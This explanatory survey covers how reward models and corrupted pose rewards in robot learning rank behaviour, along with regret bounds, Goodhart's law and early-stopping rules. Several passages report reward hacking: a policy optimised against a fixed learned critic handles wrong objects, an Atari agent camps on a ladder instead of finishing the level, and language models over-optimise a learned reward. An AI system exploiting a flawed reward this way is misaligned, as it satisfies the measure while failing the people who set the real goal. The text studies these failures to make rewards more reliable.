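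In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested for the time shortcut by playing each successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous clip. Predicted progress should rise in the forward half and fall in the reversed half, where the robot appears to undo its work. Their Cycle-VOC score averages the scores for the two halves, so a model that only tracks time gets 1 for the forward half, −1 for the reversed half and 0 overall.

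The table gives results for five models on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, with all scores multiplied by 100. Success accuracy is how often a successful run gets a higher final score than a failed one. The last column shows how often the correct instruction gets a larger gain in predicted progress than any of the four altered versions, such as one that names a different object.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Cycle-VOC | Success accuracy | Altered instructions |
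|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 59.8 | 25.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.4 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 12.8 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 29.3 |
| Robo-Dopamine-4B (2.0 preview) | 94.5 | 94.4 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 46.7 |

TOPReward has a higher value-order correlation than RoboMeter but does much worse on reversed video. If its forward half scored about as well as in the ordinary test, its reversed half scored about −43, which means its estimate of progress mostly went up while the task was being undone. RoboMeter probably did better because its training included rewound videos.

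Passing the reversed test doesn't guarantee that a reward model ranks behaviour correctly either. Robo-Dopamine, which received one demonstration of each task, tracks progress in both directions but often predicts the same gain regardless of the instruction. A learner trained on its scores could earn nearly full reward for moving the wrong object. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the demonstration more than on the instruction.

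Judging recovery from mistakes was hard for every model. In this test, the robot makes an error and then ignores it, corrects it, or tries and fails to correct it, and the model's predicted score must move in the right direction at every stage. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% of cases. Guessing the direction at random at each stage would pass about 17%, and a model that only tracks elapsed time would pass none, because the score has to fall after the error.

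Ties may explain much of why RoboReward's success accuracy of 31.3% looks worse than guessing. The model grades runs from 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues count a tie between a successful and a failed run as a miss. Kendall's tau-b would have penalised these ties less. Liang and colleagues found that the same family of models filters completed runs well, though it is the worst at detecting lost progress.

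### Comparing whole runs with human judgement

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that value-order correlation does not measure how well a robot behaves. They added up each model's rewards over a run and checked how often the totals matched human evaluators' judgements of which of two real runs was better. For three recent reward models, the totals matched on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.44–0.54 and 0.04–0.24.

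The models gave too much reward to behaviour that people would reject. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards because the robot still appeared to be making progress.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They tested this with GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model to score a robot's progress. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding examples of how the reward should drop after a failure improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the test tasks, so the gain could be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

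A competing explanation is that the models receive no force or touch signals and so miss what makes an action clumsy or dangerous. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these runs without such signals. This suggests that the video contains enough information, but it doesn't prove that failure data are the best way to teach a model to use it.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the usual signs of success are misleading. In some, the robot goes through the right motions without effect, puts the object in the wrong place, or succeeds and then loses what it achieved. In others, the camera view needed to judge the outcome is missing. The best models' final scores ranked whole runs well enough for selecting and filtering data. During a run, their scores tracked how far the run had advanced more closely than whether the task's conditions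 were met, and no model's output indicated that the decisive view was missing.

A simulator can supply a true reward at every step, which allows a more direct test. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images from 24 simulated tasks. They taught it only which of two moments had the higher true reward, reasoning that order matters more than scale. But ranking single moments correctly doesn't guarantee that policies will be ranked correctly.

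The network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of their range, but accuracy fell for larger differences. Krack and colleagues explain that an object just slipping from the gripper can look almost the same as one held firmly, even though the rewards differ greatly. They also report a gap in performance, measured by Kendall's tau, between expert and random trajectories. A result for one kind of behaviour therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other, and a learner that starts from scratch and improves passes through both.

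### How harmless noise lowers a correlation

Independent noise that averages zero leaves the average observed reward, and so the ranking of policies, unchanged. It still lowers the correlation between true and observed rewards in a sample. If the true rewards have variance V and the noise has variance s², Pearson's correlation is

√(V / (V + s²)).

The table applies this formula, and the matching ones for rho and tau, to normally distributed rewards and noise.

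| Standard deviation of the noise | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as that of the true rewards | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Three times as large | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Three times as large, averaging 100 readings per item | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The channel is the same in the last two rows, and an ideal learner would reach the same policy in both. Someone who compared single readings might discard this channel for one with a correlation of 0.8 and a fixed error that favours the wrong gait. Averaging over many readings distinguishes the two channels, because it removes the noise but not the fixed error. STARC avoids the problem if the designer applies it to the average observed rewards.

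The correlation also depends on which items are in the sample. The same noise lowers it more when the true values are close together, so a channel will seem worse on five similar gaits than on a mix of good walks and falls.

### Behaviour outside the sample

A high correlation applies only to the trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from a narrow range of situations can leave errors in other situations undetected, and recommend collecting varied ones, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards.

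Variety doesn't fully solve the problem, because one badly overrated policy hardly affects the coefficient. Suppose a reward orders 100 policies perfectly, so Kendall's tau is 1, and we then add a policy that is truly the worst but gets the highest observed return. The new policy is misordered in 100 of the 5,050 pairs, which lowers tau only to 0.96. A learner that finds this policy will prefer it to every other, so regret can be as large as possible even when tau is nearly perfect.

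How much this matters depends on how people use the reward. A reward model used to choose the best of ten finished runs only has to rank those ten. During training, it has to rank whatever behaviour the learner can find, including behaviour nobody has recorded. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward raised both the policy's success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

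Ma and colleagues' system partly addresses this by adding comparisons between newly trained agents after each round. The sample then includes behaviour that earlier rewards encouraged, so a reward that favours the same mistake gets a lower coefficient in the next round. The sample still can't include the behaviour that a new reward will encourage until someone has trained an agent on that reward.

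## Experiments with corrupted pose rewards in simulated walking robots

A low rank correlation between clean and corrupted rewards matters only if agents trained on the corrupted reward perform worse. An unreviewed student project from a Stanford course (2026) tested whether they do, using simulated walking robots. The student was interested in volleyball coaching, where software could score a player's jump and arm swing from video, and wanted to know which tracking errors would be most harmful if that score were used as a training reward.

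### Copying an expert with unreliable keypoints

The student used three standard simulated bodies: the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the full-bodied Humanoid. For each one, the experiment had the same steps:

1. Obtain an expert trained on the simulator's ordinary reward, and record 1,000 steps of its movement.
2. Train new agents with PPO on the pose reward exp(−5E). E is the sum of the squared distances between the agent's keypoints and the expert's at the same step, with all positions measured relative to the torso.
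3. Corrupt only the keypoints that enter this reward, and give the policy the true state of the simulator.
4. Score the finished policies with uncorrupted keypoints.

The corruptions included jitter of 5 or 10 cm and a constant bias of 5 or 10 cm in the feet or, on Humanoid, the arms. In the dropout conditions, the program dropped each keypoint independently with a fixed probability at every step and handled missing keypoints with one of three rules. Zero filling placed the missing keypoint at the torso. Holding reused its last visible position. Masking left it out and divided the remaining error by the number of visible keypoints.

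The student then computed Spearman's rho between the clean and corrupted rewards of single steps, first on the expert's movement and later on each trained agent's. The table gives the results when the program lost 30% of keypoints.

| Body and movement | Zero filling | Masking | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d, trained agents | 0.36 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
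| Hopper, expert | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Hopper, trained agents | 0.23 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, expert | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, trained agents | 0.23 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Zero filling ranked last on every robot body. The student warns that holding the last visible position is an optimistic case, because when losses are independent, most gaps last a single step and the held position is almost current.

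### How well the trained agents moved

The next table shows how the trained agents performed, averaged over three training runs per condition. The pose return is the sum of the clean pose rewards and can't exceed 1,000. The environment return uses the simulator's ordinary reward, which the agents never received in training. All dropout rates are 30%.

| Body and training reward | Pose return | Environment return | Steps before the end | Keypoint error |
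|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, clean | 59.5 | 448.6 | 300 | 0.066 |
| Walker2d, zero filling | 48.5 | 238.8 | 265 | 0.126 |
| Walker2d, masking | 138.9 | 915.6 | 614 | 0.058 |
| Hopper, clean | 436 | 703 | 578 | 0.0144 |
| Hopper, zero filling | 804 | 1,044 | 1,000 | 0.0064 |
| Hopper, masking | 804 | 1,034 | 1,000 | 0.0064 |
| Hopper, holding | 812 | 1,039 | 1,000 | 0.0061 |
| Humanoid, clean | 39.2 | 350 | 72 | 0.0073 |
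| Humanoid, zero filling | 24.0 | 310 | 67 | 0.0151 |
| Humanoid, masking | 20.6 | 362 | 76 | 0.0220 |
| Humanoid, arm bias of 10 cm | 34.2 | 341 | 71 | 0.0109 |

Only the Walker2d results give any support to the idea that a loss of rank agreement means a worse policy. On Walker2d, zero filling roughly doubled the keypoint error and almost halved the environment return, and masking did better than both other rewards. On Hopper, agents trained on the reward with the lowest rank correlation earned nearly twice the pose return of agents trained on the clean reward. On Humanoid, masking kept a correlation of 0.91 but produced the highest keypoint error of all eleven conditions.

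Even the Walker2d result is uncertain. The environment returns under masking had a standard deviation of 470 across the three runs. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.13 when comparing masking with zero filling and 0.23 when comparing it with the clean reward, so chance could explain either difference. The student also describes the improvement as a trend, not a conclusive result.

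None of the walkers learned to copy the expert, whose environment return was 3,469. The scores mostly reflect how long the agents stayed upright. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, Walker2d's ordinary reward includes 1 for every step on which the torso stays high and upright enough, and the run ends when it doesn't. Dividing the average return by the average number of steps gives 1.50 per step for the clean reward and 1.49 for masking. The agents trained with masking collected twice as much reward as those trained on the clean reward because they stayed up twice as long, not because they moved forward faster. Zero filling gives 0.90 per step, less than the survival bonus alone, which suggests that those walkers drifted slightly backwards.

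### Why Hopper and Humanoid are weak tests

The successful Hopper agents probably stood almost still. They lasted all 1,000 steps but had environment returns of about 1,040, against 3,421 for the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues' agent had a similar return to these agents on Hopper with a constant reward. The pose reward doesn't penalise standing still much, because positions relative to the torso don't show whether the body has moved forward. An agent that holds a posture typical of the expert can earn about 0.8 per step.

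The results for holding fit this explanation, since reusing an old position causes an error only if the body has moved since. The reward under holding had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the clean reward on the expert's fast hops, and 1.00 on the trained agents' movement.

The holding results also show how much luck affects the Hopper scores. Holding changed the reward so little that agents trained with it had nearly the same task as agents trained on the clean reward, yet their average pose return was 812, compared with 436 for the clean-reward agents. The clean runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 384 steps in how long they lasted. The student suggests that some corruptions smoothed the reward and made it easier to learn from. This could be true of masking, but holding hardly smooths anything, so smoothing can't explain its high score. A simpler explanation is that a few of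 the clean runs were unlucky.

On Humanoid, the agents trained for 200,000 steps, while the expert had needed 5 million. In every condition they fell after 65 to 86 steps on average, so differences in their keypoint errors reflect differences in how they fell.

The arm bias on Humanoid had a rank correlation of 1.00, while the keypoint error rose from 0.0073 to 0.0109. The bias should teach the agent to hold its arms in the wrong place, but this would barely affect a correlation computed on a falling robot. As the robot falls, its distance from the expert grows so much that a 10 cm shift in the arms rarely changes which of two moments ranks higher.

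But the rise in error is too small to confirm that the bias caused it. The standard deviations across runs were 0.0023 for the clean reward and 0.0046 for the arm bias. Holding with only 10% dropout also had a rank correlation of 1.00, with no bias in the arms. Its error was 0.0118.

### Random scatter in the rank correlation

The student concluded that zero filling changes how the reward ranks behaviour, not just the size of the reward. Zero filling does reorder some poses, but the low correlations don't show how large this effect is. The student compared each step's clean reward with a single random draw of its corrupted reward, so harmless noise also lowered the correlations.

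A harmless reward channel could have produced the same correlations on Hopper. Hopper has four keypoints, and zero filling can't change one of them, the torso, because its position is already zero. Suppose a channel gives zero reward whenever any of the other three keypoints is missing, and the clean reward otherwise. At 30% dropout, all three are visible 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, regardless of the pose, so the average observed reward is the clean reward multiplied by a constant of about 0.34.

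Nevertheless, the rank correlation between single rewards is low. If a share v of steps keeps its reward and no two clean rewards are equal, Spearman's rho is

v² / √(1 − (1 − v)³).

The table compares this formula with the student's measurements of zero filling on the Hopper expert.

| Dropout rate | Steps with all three keypoints visible | Rho of the harmless channel | Measured rho of zero filling |
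|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 3% | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The measured correlations are almost exactly what random scatter would produce without any reordering. On Walker2d and Humanoid, which have more keypoints to lose, the formula gives lower values than the student measured, so scatter could account for the whole drop there too. This explains how Hopper agents could learn normally from a reward with a correlation of 0.23, but it doesn't prove that zero filling is harmless, since a channel with real reordering could have the same correlation.

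Scatter can still slow training, so the worse results for zero filling on Walker2d could come from a changed ranking of policies, noisier learning within a limited number of steps, or chance.

### Masking also softened the reward

The agents trained with masking had a higher average pose return than those trained on the clean reward, 139 against 59.5. Better ranking can't explain this, because the student scored the results with the clean reward, which therefore ranks every policy correctly by definition. With the clean reward, PPO failed to find policies that this reward ranked higher. If the difference isn't chance, masking must have made the reward easier to optimise.

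The formulas suggest how masking can change the reward even when no keypoints are missing. The clean rule adds up the errors of all keypoints, while masking divides the summed error by the number of visible keypoints. On Walker2d, with all seven keypoints visible, masking turns exp(−5E) into exp(−5E/7), which penalizes the same error much less.

Both rules can be written as exp(−m/σ²), where m is the mean squared distance per keypoint and σ is a tolerance. The reward falls to 37% of its maximum when the typical keypoint is off by σ.

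| Body | Keypoints | Tolerance of the clean rule | Tolerance with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 22 cm | 45 cm |
| Walker2d | 7 | 17 cm | 45 cm |
| Humanoid | 13 | 12 cm | 45 cm |

The clean rule becomes stricter as the number of keypoints grows, so it was strictest on Humanoid, the body that is hardest to control.

A strict exponential reward gives little guidance to an agent far from the expert. On Walker2d, reducing the error E from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the clean reward by 0.004 and the masked reward by 0.036, more than eight times as much. This range is realistic, because the walkers trained on the clean reward still had an average E of about 0.5 or 0.9, depending on whether the student averaged the error over keypoints or coordinates. The masked reward, which is softer, also gives more reward for staying upright in a poor pose, which is consistent with the longer runs.

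Zero filling kept the strict sum, so it differed from masking in two ways. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out missing keypoints.

### Other evidence on the shape of tracking rewards

Systems that train humanoid robots to copy human movement usually average errors over body parts. *PHUMA* (2025) lists the reward terms of BeyondMimic, a widely used method for this training. BeyondMimic's position reward for individual body parts is an exponential of their mean squared error, with a tolerance of 30 cm, which is between the two tolerances in the student's Walker2d experiment.

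The best tolerance may also change during training. *Agility Meets Stability* (2025) notes that general tracking methods typically use one fixed tolerance for all movements. Its method keeps separate tolerances for each movement and for different body parts, and adjusts them as the agent improves. The paper reports much more efficient learning, which supports the idea that sharpness affects what an agent learns in a limited time even when the target stays the same.

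A squared-error reward avoids the fading guidance because reducing E by 0.1 raises the reward by the same amount at any distance. Smyrnakis and colleagues found only a small advantage for it in human walking. The typical hip error was 10.7° with squared errors and 11.1° with the exponential, and the step-length error was 8.5 cm against 9.0 cm. The exponential was slightly better for the knee, at 12.0° against 12.2°. The two rewards also weighted the errors differently, and only the squared one included a penalty for effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula's shape.

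Cotton (2025), in *KinTwin*, cites this comparison as showing that squared errors produce more precise tracking, which is a stronger claim than the original figures support. His system subtracts squared errors in joint angles and velocities from a constant reward for staying alive, which keeps the total mostly positive. On 2.3 hours of recorded movement from people it had not trained on, the system reproduced joint angles with an average error of 0.65°, but Cotton didn't test an exponential reward on the same data. The simulation also let the agent apply an artificial force to the pelvis. When Cotton removed this force, the failure rate rose from 3.8% to 61.2%.

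### Experiments that would separate the explanations

With a few changes, the student's setup could be used to answer the remaining questions. Walker2d's seven keypoints can be visible or missing in 128 combinations, each with a known probability, so a program could compute the exact average of the zero-filled reward for every pose. The rank correlation between this average and the clean reward would measure how much the poses are reordered, without the random scatter.

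Agents could also train on the averaged reward, which removes the scatter but leaves any reordering in place. If these agents did as badly as the ones trained on single draws, scatter wouldn't be the cause of the poor performance. It probably would be if they did as well as agents trained on the clean reward.

Averaging over draws still compares only single poses. To test how the rewards rank policies, the student could save policies from many points in training, estimate the clean and corrupted returns of each over many runs, and check which pairs change order. The test should include policies that walk, stand and fall, because a reward may rank falls correctly and still rank standing above walking.

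Matching the sharpness would need two more conditions:

- Train agents with all keypoints visible on the softer reward exp(−5E/7). If they do as well as the agents trained with masking, the softness explains the improvement.
- Train agents with masking but multiply the mean error by seven, which restores the strictness of the clean rule. If they still beat zero filling, leaving out missing keypoints helps by itself.

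Three runs per condition would be too few for any of these comparisons. A study would need about ten runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between masking and the clean reward, assuming the true gap is as large as the measured one and the runs vary as much as before.

The agents may also need to know which moment of the expert's movement they should copy. The pose reward at step 200 depends on frame 200 of the recording, but the student describes the policy's input only as the state of the body. An agent that falls behind is then compared with a pose it can't identify. Other systems supply this information, such as *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), whose policy receives the reference pose and its position in the sequence. In Cotton's system, removing only the future frames of the target raised the average joint error from 0.65° to 1.45°. Agents that could follow the clean reward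 closely would make a better baseline for measuring the effects of corruption.

### Errors in the movement to be copied

The student corrupted the agent's keypoints and left the expert's recording intact. In robotics, the errors are often in the recording. They are the same in every training run and can place the target somewhere the robot can't reach.

Many of these errors arise in retargeting, the conversion of a human movement to the proportions and joints of a robot. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) tested how much these errors affect training. They converted each of 21 human movements, which lasted from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes, for the Unitree G1 robot using four methods: PHC, ProtoMotions, their own method GMR, and the robot manufacturer's unpublished method. They then used BeyondMimic to train a separate policy on each converted movement, without adjusting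 the reward, and tested the policies in simulation.

Most of the faults did little harm to success rates. For 14 of the 21 movements, policies trained on each of the four versions succeeded in at least about 98% of runs. The table shows the clearest exceptions, giving the percentage of runs that succeeded in a second simulator that imitates the robot's real control software.

| Movement | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Manufacturer | Fault in the worst version |
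|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
| Dance 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
| Run, stop and go | 74 | 26 | 100 | 100 | Legs pass through each other |
| Dance 5 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 100 | Waist angle jumps suddenly |

A policy trained on PHC's version of another two-minute dance succeeded in nearly every run, so the length of the dances wasn't the problem. In one case, the PHC reference sank 60 cm into the ground. With BeyondMimic's tolerance of 30 cm, a robot that danced correctly on top of the floor would get only exp(−4), or about 2%, of the reward for matching the reference's position. The error wouldn't affect the rewards for matching rotation and velocity.

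The success rates also depend on the faulty reference. Araújo and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot reached the end without its height or orientation straying too far from the reference. A robot that danced far above a sunken reference could fail this test. The 0% success rate therefore shows that the policies couldn't follow the reference, but it doesn't measure how badly they danced. A policy could also succeed in every run by accurately copying a distorted movement.

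Araújo and colleagues therefore asked 20 people which of two converted movements looked more like the original. The participants preferred GMR to PHC and ProtoMotions, and preferred the manufacturer's version to GMR. This comparison checks the references against the movement the designer wanted, but it doesn't cover the trained robots' movements.

The starting frame also affected the results. The policy trained on PHC's version of "Turn 1" succeeded in 14% of runs when started at the first frame and in 100% when started at frame 49. A low score can therefore reflect a starting pose that the robot can't reach safely, even if the rest of the reference is usable.

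### Repairing a faulty reference

In *RoboForge*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added jitter, sliding feet, excessive smoothing and drift to recorded human movements. The share of movements the robot completed fell from 89.5% to 62.5%, and its average joint position error rose from 28 to 46 mm. But the tracker seems to have been trained before this test, since its score on clean movements matches the one in an earlier test of fixed trackers. The result therefore shows how a trained robot responds to bad targets, not what it would have learned from them.

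In another experiment, more relevant to training, they trained the same kind of policy from scratch on the original retargeted movements and on repaired versions. Their repair method finds and redraws damaged segments, corrects foot contacts and collisions between body parts, and then searches in a simulator for a movement the robot can perform. Policies trained on the repaired movements learned faster and reached a higher final reward on two datasets.

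The reward is higher partly because the target changed. Each policy earned its reward by matching its own reference, and the repaired references were movements that the simulated robot had already performed. Repair could make a reference easier to follow by removing the difficult part of the movement. Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since repairing deliberately damaged movements brought the human poses much closer to the undamaged originals. However, that test covers the redrawing of damaged segments before retargeting, not the later search for a movement that the robot can perform.

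*OmniTrack* (2026) compared training on raw retargeted movements with training on physically consistent versions of them. As the dataset grew, learning became much worse with the raw movements but stayed stable with the consistent versions.

A designer can change the reward instead of the reference. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) measures the horizontal distance between the reference's centre of mass and the point where its feet would press on the ground. Beyond a set distance, the method gradually reduces the tracking rewards, which gives the robot more freedom to keep its balance. This deliberately changes the ranking of policies, because a robot loses less reward when it leaves the reference to avoid a fall.

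*KungfuAthleteBot* trains a robot to copy movements reconstructed from video. A video shows where the body was but not the forces that moved it, so the fastest part of a reconstructed jump or kick may be physically impossible for the robot. The method therefore rewards the robot for matching the reconstructed movement when it can and, when it can't, for returning to a standing position from which it can resume tracking.

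## What decides whether a changed ranking does harm

Nearly every measurement error changes the ranking of some policies, but many of these changes do little or no harm. The harm depends on how large the error is compared with the differences between policies, and on which policies the learner can reach.

### Errors smaller than the gap between policies

Let J(π) be a policy's true expected return and Ĵ(π) its observed one, and suppose the two differ by at most e for every policy. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest observed return. Then

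J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e ≤ J(π̂) + 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher observed return than π̂. The regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), is therefore at most 2e. Suppose the best policy's return is 10, another policy's is 8, and the channel reports both as 9. Then e is 1, and a learner that picks the second policy loses 2, which is the full 2e.

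The proof uses only the errors on π* and π̂, so swaps among poor policies don't harm an ideal learner unless one of those policies ends up ranked first. For the walker with true returns of 10, 8 and 3, errors below 1 leave the long stride in first place. Harmless changes don't count towards e. Channel A halves every return, which produces errors of up to 5, but doubling its output brings e to zero.

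Swaps among poor policies can matter to a learner that stops early. If training ends at a policy whose observed return is k below the highest available, the regret is at most 2e + k, by the same argument.

A designer usually knows more about errors in single rewards than about errors in returns. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, a discounted return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, e is 1 and the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the regret is at most 2% of that. However, the bound needs a limit on the error in every state. One badly overrated state is enough to make e large, which is why Everitt and colleagues rejected this kind of assumption.

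### A small distortion with a large effect

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that looks small but makes the worst policy rank first. It arises when a reward gives credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes the second reason for the first will keep serving vegetables to a person who dislikes them, instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

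Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability p at each step and then reaches the instrumental goal.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

We measure success by the average reward per step over an endless run. Take p = 0.01 and M = 20. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the other two, so it earns 19 every 102 steps. Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else.

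| Policy | True average reward | Observed average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 1 |

The learner settles at the instrumental goal, and no policy has a lower true average. If the faulty reward there is M/20, as it is here, this happens whenever p is below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues measure the distortion by its degree of conflation β. A reward has degree β if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value of the state. The value of a state here is the advantage in future reward that an agent gains by being there. The faulty reward in the table has a β of about 0.10, and with these values of p and M, a β of just over 0.06 would make staying the best policy. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the learner ends up at the instrumental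 goal once M is large enough and p small enough.

This is compatible with the 2e bound. An error of 2 is small beside a reward of 20, but the agent collects that reward only once in 102 steps. All policies have true averages between −1 and 0.19, so an error of 2 per step is larger than the whole range. The bound allows a regret of up to 4, so it doesn't rule out any policy in this environment. To judge an error, a designer has to compare it with the differences between policies' returns, because comparing it with the largest reward is misleading.

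An environment is this sensitive when the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards but can easily revisit a low-reward state that leads to one. Marklund and colleagues point to Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder leads to a key that the player needs to finish the level. Finishing ends the level, so the agent could collect the learned reward for the ladder far more often than the real reward for finishing.

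Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can produce this error even when the person makes no mistake. These methods assume that people prefer the clip with more reward, but people may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, unlimited data yield a reward equal to the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example with p = 0.01, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

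Potential shaping could use the same values safely, because an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would earn no bonus for doing so.

Marklund and colleagues prove their sensitivity results only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards.

### Training that goes too far

A learner may pass through good policies on its way to a bad one. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens to rewards.

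Their explanation again treats each policy as a point given by its visit counts. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the policies that never choose at random. Each reward's return rises fastest in a particular direction in this space. The angle between the directions for the true and observed rewards is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

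Suppose a learner starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the observed return fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, the true return rises too. Eventually the learner reaches a face and can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in the direction that still raises the observed return fastest. The true return can start to fall along this new path only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the observed reward and the perpendicular to the face.

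Suppose the walker picks one of its three gaits at every step. The true rewards are 10 for the long stride, 8 for the shuffle and 3 for the stumble, while the rewards measured through channel B are 5, 7 and 1.5. The learner starts by using each gait a third of the time.

| Point in training | Stride, shuffle, stumble | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
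| The learner reaches the edge | 39%, 61%, 0% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| End | 0%, 100%, 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 |

At first the learner improves mainly by stumbling less, since stumbling scores lowest under both rewards. Once it no longer stumbles, it can raise the observed reward only by replacing strides with shuffles, which lowers the true reward. The true reward therefore rises by 1.8 and then falls by 0.8.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each one, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and formed ten observed rewards by mixing the two in different proportions. They then optimized policies for each observed reward, allowing less and less randomness. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts every drop, however small, and depends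 on how they chose the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

Karwowski and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues, who trained language models to maximize a learned reward. As training continued, the models' score under a trusted reward rose and then fell. The fall was less pronounced when the learned reward came from a larger model or was trained on more data.

### When to stop

A designer who can limit the angle between the two rewards to at most θ can stop before the true return falls. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues tells the designer to stop at the first step where

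(gain in observed return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the observed reward's direction in the space of visit counts. The left side shrinks as the learner runs into more faces. Once it drops below the right side, at least one reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued.

In the example, ‖R‖ is 3.94 and the angle is 37°, so the limit is 2.38. The learner gains 3.94 per unit of distance before it reaches the edge and 1.41 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is 8.8. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20° would use a limit of 1.35 and let the learner continue to the shuffle.

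Stopping early can also lose true reward. Suppose the true rewards were 8, 10 and 3, so that the shuffle was the best gait. That reward function also lies within 37° of the observed one, and the rule would stop the learner at 9.2 when it could have reached 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Losses varied widely between runs, and in the random networks half of the runs lost almost nothing.

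The rule also requires visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment. A reader of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the paper to a wider audience, suspects that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In the reader's example, an agent playing Mario gets a reward for moving right. Early in training, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule might stop training before Mario learns to jump over it. Another reader replies that limiting the angle excludes rewards that strongly oppose the observed one, such as a reward for falling into pits. How a designer could establish such a limit remains an open question. Another commenter doubts that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through visit counts.

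### Behaviour that the data don't cover

John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in the comments on the post. He uses the 2e argument to conclude that pursuing a reward would do little harm if the reward were approximately right everywhere. In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the measure is far from right once behaviour changes. For example, British officials paid for dead snakes to reduce the number of snakes, but the count of dead snakes stopped being a reasonable measure of progress when people began farming snakes for the payment.

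One of the paper's authors accepts much of this. The paper measures how far apart two rewards are by the angle between them, which gives equal weight to all states and actions. People usually judge a reward by the behaviour they have seen, and two rewards can agree closely on that behaviour while the angle between them is large.

A reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret if a policy often visits state-action pairs that were rare in the test data. Suppose a designer tests a reward model on recorded behaviour and finds an average error of δ per step. Let κ be the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the recordings. The model's estimate of the policy's average reward can then be wrong by at most κδ. If one pair makes up a thousandth of the recordings and the model gives it a reward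 of 1 instead of 0, the mistake adds only 0.001 to the average error. But for a policy that spends all its time on that pair, κ is 1,000 and the error can reach 1.

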